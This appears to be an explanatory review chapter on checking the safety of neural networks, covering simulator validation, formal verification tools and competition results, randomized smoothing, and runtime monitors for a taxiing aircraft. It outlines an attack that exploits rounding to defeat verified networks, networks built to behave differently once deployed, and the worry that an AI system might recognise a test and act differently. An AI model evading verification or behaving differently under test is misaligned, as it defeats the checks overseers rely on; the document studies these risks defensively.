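Even a complete list of parameters is of little use if the simulated car behaves differently from the real one. Zhao and colleagues propose checking this by comparing failure rates. The testers choose a tolerance and a confidence level, run similar situations on the road and in the simulator, and accept the simulator if the two estimated rates are close enough.

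In their worked example, a near miss counts as a failure, and the failure rates on the road and in simulation must agree within 2 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. The car has 17 near misses in 500 situations on the road (3.4 percent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 percent), which gives only 83 percent confidence that the rates agree that closely. Doubling the simulated runs raises the confidence to 91 percent, which is still too low. The testers then improve the simulator, which now produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9 percent) and passes. With 50,000 further runs, they estimate the near-miss rate at 2.83 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 2.7 to 3.0 percent.

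That narrow interval describes the simulator. The 500 road situations alone put the real rate between about 1.8 and 5.0 percent, and more simulation cannot narrow this range unless the testers have other reasons to trust the simulator. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such trust has to come partly from the quality of the physical models and of the simulator's development. They also note that the simulated and real rates could agree even if the failures were completely different.

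The check is weakest for rare failures. If a hazard causes a failure in one of every 10,000 real situations, a sample of 500 situations from the road will contain no such failure about 95 percent of the time. A simulator that lacks the hazard will also show none, so the two will agree. Zhao and colleagues suggest treating the two kinds of error differently, because a simulated failure that never happens on the road may be tolerable, but a hazard the simulator misses can be catastrophic. They also want developers to repeat the check as the fleet collects more miles.

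Fleet records can mislead if they leave out details. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly (a false alarm) or by allowing something dangerous (a miss). Some logs record that the monitor failed but not how. An assessor might expect treating all failures alike to be a cautious choice.

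Salako and Muhammad show that this can be far too optimistic. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports. The method finds the lowest confidence in the monitor consistent with those beliefs and the record. In their example, the assessor is 90 percent sure beforehand that the monitor fails in at most about one in 9 billion decisions, and wants 95 percent confidence in an upper limit on its failure rate.

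Not knowing the type of failure makes no difference as long as the monitor doesn't fail. But if it fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who doesn't know the type calculates that roughly 10 billion more correct decisions will restore the lost confidence. An assessor who does know the type needs about 10 trillion. If this second assessor also considers it possible that a good monitor would never fail in that way, no number of correct decisions is enough.

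Knowing more about a failure can leave an assessor less confident. Suppose the failure was a miss, and the assessor's prior beliefs allow that a good monitor almost never misses anything and that nearly all its rare failures are false alarms. A single miss is then strong evidence that this is not a good monitor. An assessor who knows only that a failure occurred never has to consider this. Salako and Muhammad propose doing the calculation for every combination of failure types that could have produced the record, and using the lowest confidence. The numbers in their example are illustrative, so the factor of a thousand may not apply to a real car.

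Their paper also shows that records from the road aren't always an independent check on simulation. When a monitor makes a car brake and nothing bad happens, the log can't show whether braking was necessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without braking, and Salako and Muhammad warn that the answer depends on the model used. So for many false alarms, the evidence from real operation comes partly from a simulator.

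### Writing down how often things happen

Importance sampling and the calculation of remaining risk both require the frequency of each condition. An operational design domain usually specifies which conditions are allowed, but not how often they occur. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a technical report from the company ITPower Solutions, Wiesbrock (2026) proposes adding these frequencies.

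The example is a driverless train that has to detect obstacles. Engineers first list what can occur and divide each property into classes. For example, a stretch of track consists of segments, each with a class of length, a class of curvature and a direction. A signal has a type, a state and a position. Every combination of classes is an abstract test case. The engineers then state how common each class is and how properties influence each other. For example, a high-speed line has few tight curves, and there are fewer pedestrians on rainy days. Software uses these statements to calculate the probability of every combination, so the engineers don't have to enter each one by hand. Testers can then draw cases at random according to these probabilities and turn them into simulated scenes.

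Wiesbrock rejects a basic assumption of stress testing. He argues that single counterexamples can't show that a neural network is defective, because researchers can always find an input it gets wrong, and that only failure rates on representative tests are meaningful. This reasoning works when a requirement limits the failure rate, but not when it forbids an outcome altogether. A train operator who learns of a realistic scene in which the system overlooks a child on the track would be unlikely to wait for failure rates before acting.

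Wiesbrock's approach does provide a stopping rule. He gives a formula for the number of tests needed to distinguish a system at the allowed failure probability p₀ from one that fails half as often. If the testers accept a 5 percent risk of each kind of wrong decision, they need about 31.5/p₀ tests. In one of his examples, a system should detect people on the track 99.9999 percent of the time, so p₀ is one in a million and the testers would need about 32 million scenes with a person in them. Wiesbrock recognises that labelling so much data is very time-consuming and recommends simulation, which brings back the question of how closely the simulator matches reality.

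The probabilities may be wrong as well. Ideally, engineers would keep dividing the classes until the system was equally likely to fail on any two cases from the same class. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible with realistic resources, and argues that any approximation of the real frequencies is better than none. He is probably right for an ordinary accuracy figure, but when failure rates are very low, a mistake about how often one dangerous condition occurs can determine the result. If the engineers assume that people appear on the track in thick fog once in 100,000 scenes and the true figure is once in 10,000, their estimate of the failures in fog will be ten times too low.

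Other people can at least check an explicit list of frequencies. A railway could compare the assumed share of foggy scenes with records from its own lines. If the share were wrong, the testers could reweight their results without rerunning the tests, provided they had tested enough foggy scenes.

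## What can formal verification prove about every input in a region?

When a search finds no failure, a better search might still find one. Formal verification can settle the matter for a stated region of inputs, because it works from the network's weights instead of trying inputs one at a time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the task as

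for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds

where f is the network, X is the region and ψ is the property that the output must have. For a camera that reads road signs, X could be every version of one photograph in which no pixel is more than 1 percent lighter or darker, and ψ could be that the network still recognises a stop sign. Engineers have to choose both, and a proof is no more useful than that choice.

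Provers, the programs that look for such proofs, usually check whether X contains any input that violates the property. If a prover shows that there is none, the property holds at every point of X. If there is one, the prover returns it as a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once.

### Units that are on or off

Provers work best on networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant to get a number z, and passes on

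ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A unit is therefore either on, passing z along unchanged, or off, passing along zero. If engineers knew which units were on, the network would reduce to one linear formula, and linear programming, a fast standard technique, could find its lowest value over the region. But which units are on depends on the input. An exact search can try every combination, but that means solving up to 2ⁿ linear problems for n units, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

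*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to skip most of these cases. The program gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first ignores the connection between them. It uses the simplex method, a linear programming algorithm, to look for values that satisfy all the linear constraints and violate the property. Then it repairs the pairs that break the rule "output = max(0, input)", one after another. It only occasionally has to split a case, by assuming that a unit is on and trying "off" if that leads to a contradiction. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists. Katz and colleagues found that the program could ignore many of the ReLUs altogether.

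Another approach, bound propagation, starts from the input ranges and calculates, layer by layer, a range certain to contain each unit's value, without splitting the problem into cases. This is quick, but the final range may be too wide to show whether the property holds. Branch and bound combines the two approaches. The prover calculates bounds and, if they are too wide, splits the problem in two and calculates new bounds for each part. It continues until it has proved the property for every part, found a counterexample or run out of time.

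### A proof worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs:

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The property is that f never falls below −0.5. Random tests would all pass, but they would check only a finite number of points in the square.

The simplest kind of bound propagation tracks an interval for each quantity. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does its ReLU. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The lowest value of f that these intervals allow is 0 − 1 = −1, and the highest is 2 − 0 = 2. The interval [−1, 2] contains every value of f, but it extends below −0.5, so the proof fails.

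The interval is too wide because the calculation treats the two ReLUs as unrelated. For f to reach −1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) would have to be 0 and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) would have to be 1. The first happens only when x₁ and x₂ are both 0, and the second only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, so no input satisfies both conditions.

Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ restores the connection. The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so its ReLU changes nothing, and two cases remain:

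- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then f = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂.
- If x₁ < x₂, then f = x₁ + x₂.

Neither expression can be negative when the inputs are nonnegative, so f is at least 0 at every point in the square, which proves the property.

A prover could also split the inputs. If it cuts the square into four squares with sides of 0.5 and repeats the interval calculation on each, it gets lower bounds of −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which are just enough for the proof.

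Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. CROWN, a method that Vorobyov and Ilyushin build on, encloses each ReLU between straight lines and writes the bounds as formulas in the original inputs. If z ranges from l (below zero) to u (above zero), ReLU(z) is never more than u(z − l)/(u − l). For z = x₁ − x₂ this is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so

f ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5

and the right-hand side is never below −0.5. One calculation proves the property. The same calculation would fail to prove that f ≥ −0.4, although this is also true, and the prover would then have to split after all. The leading tools calculate bounds of this kind for thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor, and go on splitting the parts that remain unsettled.

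### Collision avoidance with five inputs

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, five inputs that describe the encounter, including the speed and course of both aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn.

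Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network always gives "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never gives it if the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. These proofs cover whole ranges of distances, speeds and angles, which no list of test encounters could do. They also proved that small disturbances to some individual inputs would not change the advice.

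The same networks are now a standard test for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a contest in which tools had to check ten properties from the Reluplex study, four on all 45 networks and six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. In the original study, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, each tool had 116 seconds per problem, and three tools solved all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47.

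The prototype networks violate a required property in a quarter of the cases checked. Each counterexample is a specific encounter, described by five numbers, that a developer can examine and use to correct the network. The winning tool often finished a proof in about two seconds. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement since 2017, and better algorithms probably explain much of the rest.

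Having only five inputs makes such proofs feasible for two reasons. First, it limits which combinations of units can be on and off. Each unit in a network's first layer switches along a flat boundary in the space of inputs, and 50 such boundaries can divide a five-dimensional space into at most about 2.4 million pieces, each with one combination. With 50 or more inputs, all 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations could occur. If the 300 units form six layers of 50, the same reasoning limits the whole network to about 10³⁸ combinations instead of 10⁹⁰. That is still far too many to list, so the prover also has to dismiss large groups at once.

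The other reason is that a prover can split the region itself into smaller boxes. Halving the range of every input gives only 32 boxes for five inputs, but the number grows exponentially with more inputs, as in the covering calculation for tests. A prover still has an advantage over testing because it computes its bounds from the weights, so it needs no separate guarantee of how fast the output can change, and it only needs to split boxes whose bounds are too loose.

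Researchers sometimes reduce an image to a few inputs for verification. One problem set in the 2026 competition joins an aircraft-taxiing controller to a second network that generates the camera image. The combined network's four inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 of these problems. Their proofs cover only the images that the second network can generate.

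### Why an exact answer can take so long

Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and a fast method for one would give fast methods for all of them.

A logic puzzle shows why. Suppose we want to know whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, such as "a or b or not c". Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then

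1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

equals 1 exactly when the condition is met. A network input can also take values between 0 and 1, but a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1, so we can require that as well. Asking whether any input gives 1 for every condition and 0 for every one of these checks is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. A prover that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every puzzle of this kind, including ones with hundreds of variables that defeat all known methods.

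This result is about the worst case, and real networks are often much easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues report on 100 networks that encode puzzles of this kind with up to 100 variables, half of them solvable. Four tools determined whether each puzzle was solvable. Two others found solutions to all 50 solvable puzzles but could not prove that any of the other 50 was unsolvable. Such a proof is harder because it has to rule out every possibility, whereas one lucky guess can find a counterexample.

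Most provers for large networks don't guarantee an answer, which *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attributes to computational hardness. These tools are sound, meaning they never declare a false property proved, but incomplete, meaning they may return "unknown" for a true property, as the interval calculation did for f ≥ −0.5. An incomplete tool can waste an engineer's time, but it won't give false reassurance as long as it is sound. A complete prover would eventually settle every question, but possibly not before the project ends.

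The ranges in bound propagation tend to widen with every layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this when they replaced some of CROWN's linear bounds with plain intervals to save memory. In a network with four layers of 256 units, the final bounds moved by up to 5.6. In a six-layer network, they moved by up to 792, which left them correct but useless for most purposes. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, says that severe overestimates can lead these methods into "stupid mistakes", but that they work well in practice.

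By contrast, SobolBox, another entrant in the 2026 competition, is unsound. It tries many well-spread inputs, searches near those that gave the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. On the collision-avoidance networks, it settled 157 of the 186 problems and got none wrong. On a set of 21 problems about networks that generate images, it got two wrong. A good search can be right nearly all the time, but an engineer can't tell from its output which answers to distrust.

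### What provers could settle in 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered the competition in 2025. Eleven entered in 2026, when the main track had 3,373 problems on networks with between 100 and 138 million parameters, and the average time limit was under two and a half minutes.

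α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound tool that starts from CROWN's linear bounds, won. It settled 3,164 problems, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote over two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple entry looked for counterexamples and then calculated bounds without splitting. It settled 46 percent, though unlike the two leading tools, it ran without a graphics processor.

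The 94 percent depends heavily on the choice of problems. Nearly a third of them concern tiny sentence classifiers, and without those the winner's share falls to 91 percent. These are its results on some of the sets:

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Inputs | Time limit per problem | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
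| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

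The number of parameters poorly predicts how hard a network is to verify. The winner settled every problem on the network with 138 million parameters but fewer than two thirds of those on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the problems on the large network let only a single pixel change. In a small region, most units are either on for every input or off for every input, so the prover has little to split. The results also depend on how the problems were selected. For both the transformers and the 100-class photographs, the people who set the problems had removed images that a basic method could already verify, so the share solved is weak evidence of how often a prover would succeed on images from ordinary use.

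A study that Ladner and colleagues describe gives a better indication. It used complete test sets, allowed 1,000 seconds per image, and tested networks specially trained to make proofs easier. One network classified 83.5 percent of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. For 66.0 percent of the photographs, the prover could also show that no change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in any pixel would alter the answer. Another 17.5 percent were classified correctly but without a proof. The prover ran out of time on at most 6.6 percent, so for at least 10.9 percent it found a tiny change that makes the network wrong.

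For larger changes, up to 8/255 or about 3 percent of the brightness range, the highest share of images with a proof for any network was 35.5 percent. That network classified 57.2 percent of unaltered images correctly, while the best ordinary classifier in Recht and colleagues' comparison scored 98.4 percent. A developer who wants such proofs for a camera may have to accept a component that makes far more mistakes on ordinary images.

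Verification tools can themselves be wrong. The organisers counted one incorrect result from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT, and 58 from nnenum, including violations reported without a valid counterexample. They usually don't know the right answers in advance, so a false "proved" comes to light only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer set, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner, but it had given wrong answers on other sets, including three on the collision-avoidance networks. The transformer set contains almost no problems with known counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues warn that it may therefore fail to expose an unsound tool. In the long run, the organisers want every tool to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it.

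### A certificate from random noise

Randomised smoothing doesn't analyse a network's weights, so it works on networks of any design. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier g from an existing classifier f. To classify an image x, g adds random noise to many copies of x, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label. The noise for each pixel is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

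Suppose that f returns the label "stop sign" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. Moving the image by a distance r also moves the cloud of noisy copies, and some copies may now get another label. In the worst case, the share of "stop sign" falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. As long as this share stays above one half, g cannot change its answer. The certified radius is therefore

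R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1.

Nobody can calculate p exactly, so engineers estimate it from a sample, which makes the certificate a statistical claim with a stated confidence instead of a proof. If n noisy copies all get the same expected label, the zero-failure bound from ordinary testing gives a p of at least 0.05^(1/n) with 95 percent confidence. A thousand copies give a radius of at most 2.75σ. A hundred thousand copies raise this only to about 4σ, and a radius of 5.5σ would take roughly 158 million. Engineers can instead increase σ, but stronger noise hides more of the image and makes g less accurate.

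The extra computation is also needed in deployment, because the certificate applies to g and not to the original network. A car that classified 30 frames a second using a thousand noisy copies of each would have to run the network 30,000 times a second.

Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, where they said no other certified defence had yet proved feasible. Their classifier labelled 49 percent of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. A radius of 0.5 allows one colour value of a single pixel to change by half the brightness range. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet input, each can change by only about a third of one brightness step. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that the usual kind of noise can certify only a ball of this shape around an input. Fog or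 a shadow changes thousands of pixels by many steps, so the resulting image lies far outside the certified ball.

### How far proofs reach into transformers

Large language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than the networks in the collision-avoidance study. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) attributes this to the attention mechanism, which multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, then passes the results through softmax, a function that turns scores into shares adding up to one. Neither step becomes linear when a prover fixes some units as on or off. The transformers in the 2026 competition had only two or three layers, used a simpler substitute for one of the usual components, and classified about 60 percent of images correctly.

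Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied much larger models, versions of the language model GPT-2 with 124 million and 355 million parameters. They looked mainly at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier words it draws on. For example, they asked whether a head would keep giving the most weight to the same word if the numbers representing the words changed slightly. On the larger model they could certify 41.1 percent of cases, taking about 45 minutes per sample, although a search for violations suggested as many as 90.9 percent might be stable.

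A check over a region can provide information that tests on individual sentences don't. Earlier researchers had looked at individual sentences and given two heads in GPT-2 the same role. Under very small changes, Zhang and colleagues could certify one head on all 60 test sentences but the other on only one.

The regions are tiny, however. The changes that Zhang and colleagues allowed were typically 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest different word, so the region around a sentence contains no other sentence. Their certificates for several layers also rely on a sampled error estimate multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, but a sampled estimate cannot rule one out as a proof would.

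Some tools can calculate bounds for still larger networks. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports running one on an image classifier with 13.6 million units. Memory is a common limit. In an experiment by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, a network with a single very wide layer used 27 gigabytes on one graphics processor, and dividing the work between two processors halved that. More processors can therefore help bound propagation handle larger networks, but they don't stop the bounds from widening with depth.

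For text, the number of inputs in the region is a further obstacle. A developer might want a proof that a model never gives a certain kind of answer to any prompt of up to ten tokens (words or word fragments). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ such prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a prover that can only query the model would have to try them all in the worst case. A proof is feasible only if the set of prompts has a structure that the prover can use, such as a fixed grammar.

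The 2026 competition included a more modest use of proofs for text, on sentence classifiers. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 ReLUs uses 30 numbers to decide, for instance, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The provers checked only the small network. Each region was a box containing the reworded versions of one sentence, and the provers checked whether the network gave the right answer everywhere inside it. The network did so in 418 of the 1,080 boxes. In the other 662, the provers found a point where it was wrong, even though the developers had trained it to withstand such changes.

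## What does a proof about a network leave unproved?

Provers work on a mathematical description of a network, but the people who rely on the result want to know about a car or an aircraft. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, call a claim about the description an abstract guarantee, and a claim about the real system in its real surroundings an operational guarantee. Assumptions connect the two:

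abstract guarantee + assumptions that are true ⇒ operational guarantee

If an assumption is false, the proof is still mathematically correct, but nobody can draw a conclusion about the vehicle from it. These assumptions may concern what the engineers chose to prove, the computer that runs the network, or the rest of the system.

### No formula for a pedestrian

To prove that a camera network detects every pedestrian, engineers would need to define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to write that set as a formula over pixel values. *Science of Safe AI* describes this as a general weakness of formal verification, because properties that depend on what an input means typically have no analytical form. Engineers therefore often start from one photograph and prove that small changes to its pixels don't change the network's answer.

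This is a weak property. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, define it as the network giving every image in the region the same label as the original photograph. A network that labels every image "empty road" has this property for all photographs and changes of any size. If engineers require the correct label instead, somebody first has to label the photograph. The proof then covers one test example and the images close to it, but the photographs are still a test set that may contain no images of snow.

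Ordinary weather also takes images outside such regions. A light haze that blends each pixel with 20 percent white changes a black pixel by more than six times the 8/255 limit in the CIFAR-10 proofs.

Some weather effects can be written as a formula. A uniform haze of strength t turns a pixel value x into (1 − t)x + t, so engineers can use a prover to check every t from 0 to 0.2. That region has one variable instead of thousands. But real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a realistic formula also needs the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Glare depends on the lens and the angle of the sun, and no formula covers a kind of vehicle that nobody has built yet.

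### Proofs over generated images

The best available answer is to verify the camera network together with one that generates its images, as in the taxiing problems of the 2026 competition. If the generator G draws each image from the aircraft's true position and heading, s, and a few numbers z for surroundings such as the lighting, the prover tries to show that

for every s in S and every z in Z, |f(G(s, z)) − s| ≤ τ

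where f is the camera network and τ is the largest acceptable error. The region now has a practical meaning, such as every position within 8 m of the centreline in any lighting the generator can produce.

S. M. Katz, Corso, Strong and Kochenderfer published an early study of this approach in 2022. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues object in a later paper on TaxiNet, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), that the approach provides no guarantees. A real image may differ from every image the generator can produce.

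Engineers could allow for this by proving the property for every image within a distance ε of a generated one. The proof would then cover any real image that lies that close to a generated image with the right position and heading. Engineers would still have to measure whether real images lie that close. If 10,000 fresh camera images all pass this check, the zero-failure bound still allows about 3 in 10,000 images from the same conditions to fail it. The proof establishes how the network behaves near generated images, but doubt about the generator remains, and testing reduces that doubt no faster than before.

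### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Proofs usually treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round the results. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer does the addition first, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. If it subtracts the two large numbers first, the answer is 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and different software adds them in different orders, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

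Jia and Rinard showed that an attacker can exploit these differences. They trained two small networks to resist pixel changes, one on handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10, and used a prover called MIPVerify that is supposed to give exact answers. The attack has three steps:

1. Dim a photograph until the prover only just declares the network safe around it.
2. Ask the prover for the image in that region that comes closest to changing the network's answer.
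3. Make random changes of about two ten-millionths of the brightness range to that image until rounding tips the answer over.

They tried this on 32 photographs from each collection with five common ways of running the network, 320 cases in all. In 82 cases they found an image that the network misclassified although the prover had ruled out any such error. They found one in 32 of 64 cases with Winograd convolution, a fast method that has larger rounding errors than the others, and in 8 of 64 with the most resistant method.

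These images were exactly at the limit of what the prover would accept, and few ordinary images are. A prover that calculates looser bounds, such as CROWN, also leaves some room for rounding error. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digit images and none of the dimmed ones. However, Jia and Rinard could design a network that CROWN wrongly certified on all five implementations.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) took this further by building networks that detect how the computer carries out its arithmetic, such as the order and precision of the operations, and behave differently in deployment. All the provers they tested were vulnerable. The risk is therefore greatest for a buyer who accepts a network from an untrusted supplier because it passed verification. A developer who trained the network honestly faces less risk from rounding, but still lacks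 a proof about the program that will actually run.

Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of verifying a slightly larger region than the claim requires, for example 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999. They point out that the prover's own calculations also contain rounding errors, which in some networks can be much larger than the extra margin. They prefer provers that round every bound outwards and account for how the deployed software calculates. Such a proof is valid only for that software, so switching to a faster chip with lower precision can invalidate it.

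Another option is to restrict the network to coarsely spaced numbers. If every exact result is a multiple of some step, and the rounding error is always less than half a step, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result, so the prover's results match the deployed network's exactly. Jia and Rinard note that there is much less research on training and verifying such networks than ordinary ones.

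### Leaving the camera network out

Even a correct proof about the deployed network covers only one part of the system. Some of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found arose partly from the pilots' slow responses, and many of TaxiNet's errors do no harm. Engineers have to analyse the closed loop to tell harmless errors from dangerous ones.

Păsăreanu and colleagues do this without analysing the network. Their method, assume-guarantee reasoning, separates the camera and network from the controller and moving aircraft. If the controller and aircraft are safe whenever the estimates they receive satisfy some condition A, and the camera and network always produce estimates that satisfy A, then the whole system is safe. The method derives A automatically.

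The researchers first describe the controller and the aircraft as a finite list of states. The aircraft is in the left, centre or right band of the taxiway, each a little over 5 m wide, and points left, straight or right. After each estimate, the controller orders a left turn, a right turn or no turn, and the model gives the next state. A move counts as a violation if it breaks the 8 m limit on position or the 35-degree limit on heading.

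The next step of the analysis allows any estimates, however wrong. A program finds and removes every sequence of estimates that can end in a violation. The remaining sequences define the weakest assumption, which is the most permissive condition on the estimates that still keeps the aircraft safe. The table shows this assumption for the simplest model, which has nine possible estimates, eight of them wrong in any given state.

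| True state of the aircraft | Safe commands | Wrong estimates that do no immediate harm |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, pointing straight | Any | 8 of 8 |
| Centre, pointing left | Straight on, right | 5 of 8 |
| Centre, pointing right | Straight on, left | 5 of 8 |
| Left band, pointing straight | Straight on, right | 5 of 8 |
| Right band, pointing straight | Straight on, left | 5 of 8 |
| Left band, pointing left | Right only | 2 of 8 |
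| Right band, pointing right | Left only | 2 of 8 |

An aircraft in the centre that points straight ahead can tolerate any single mistake by the network. If the network wrongly places it in the left band, the controller turns right, and the aircraft ends up in the right band pointing right, where only a left turn is safe. If the network repeats its mistake, the controller turns right again and the aircraft exceeds its heading limit. The second error is dangerous only because of the first, so scoring the network on separate images cannot reveal the danger.

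Testers can also use the analysis to check whether the network's estimate for each image would lead to a safe command, which is a better test than whether the estimate is correct. The paper reports error rates on 11,108 test images. If errors in position and heading are independent, those rates imply that when the aircraft is in the right-hand band and pointing right, the network estimates both correctly 31 percent of the time, but its estimate leads to the safe command 74 percent of the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that if every estimate passes this kind of check, the whole modelled system is safe.

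TaxiNet clearly doesn't pass, and the researchers consider it infeasible to prove anything comparable about the camera and the network. They instead use the assumption as a runtime monitor that stops the system as soon as the estimates depart from the permitted sequences. A second program confirmed that, with this monitor, the modelled aircraft never violates either requirement.

In the simplest model, the monitor has only 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft together. With 101 position bands instead of three, it has 301 states, compared with 92,709, and the program derived it in 82 seconds. The size of the camera network makes no difference because the calculation doesn't use the network.

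But a monitor that guarantees safety may stop the aircraft too often to be useful. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of a stop approaches 1 as the run gets longer, although more slowly for a more accurate network. At the paper's error rates, and assuming that successive errors are independent, the monitor would stop the aircraft after about 15 steps on average.

The guarantee also depends on how the aircraft moves in the model. It starts in the centre, pointing straight, and each command has exactly one effect, so the monitor can calculate the aircraft's true state from its starting state and the commands. If real motion were this predictable, the aircraft would hardly need a camera. If the model included gusts of wind, the monitor would have to allow for every state the aircraft might be in, and Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that sometimes no condition on the estimates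 alone can guarantee safety. They expect the method to extend to more realistic models of motion, but the case study doesn't test this.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to apply the same scheme to AI systems in general, including ones far more capable than TaxiNet. Their position paper has 17 authors, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In their definition, a guaranteed safe system comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

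- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. It should include every future effect that matters for safety and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Ideally, society would decide this by collective deliberation.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. The result may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

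The taxiing study has all three on a tiny scale: the list of states, the limits of 8 m and 35 degrees, and the program that traces the sequences.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a dangerous system. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. They cite bridge building as a precedent for using theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better understanding of engineering later cut the rate to below 0.4 percent per decade.

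The scheme's most obvious difficulty is the specification. "Never harm a human" needs formal definitions of harm and of what it means to cause it. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that neither is easy to formalise, but reply that theoretical definitions exist, that engineers can sometimes define harm for a particular setting, and that a system can be checked against several specifications at once. This reply is convincing for a machine with a narrow task. For a general assistant, whose users may ask for anything, using several incomplete definitions reduces the risk of a gap but does not prove that there is none.

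The world model is a harder problem, because a guarantee relative to a wrong model may be false without any sign of the error. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using a range of models and cautious approximations. They also point out that tests rest on strong assumptions, such as future inputs resembling past ones. That is fair, but it doesn't show that a world model's assumptions are more likely to be true than those behind a test.

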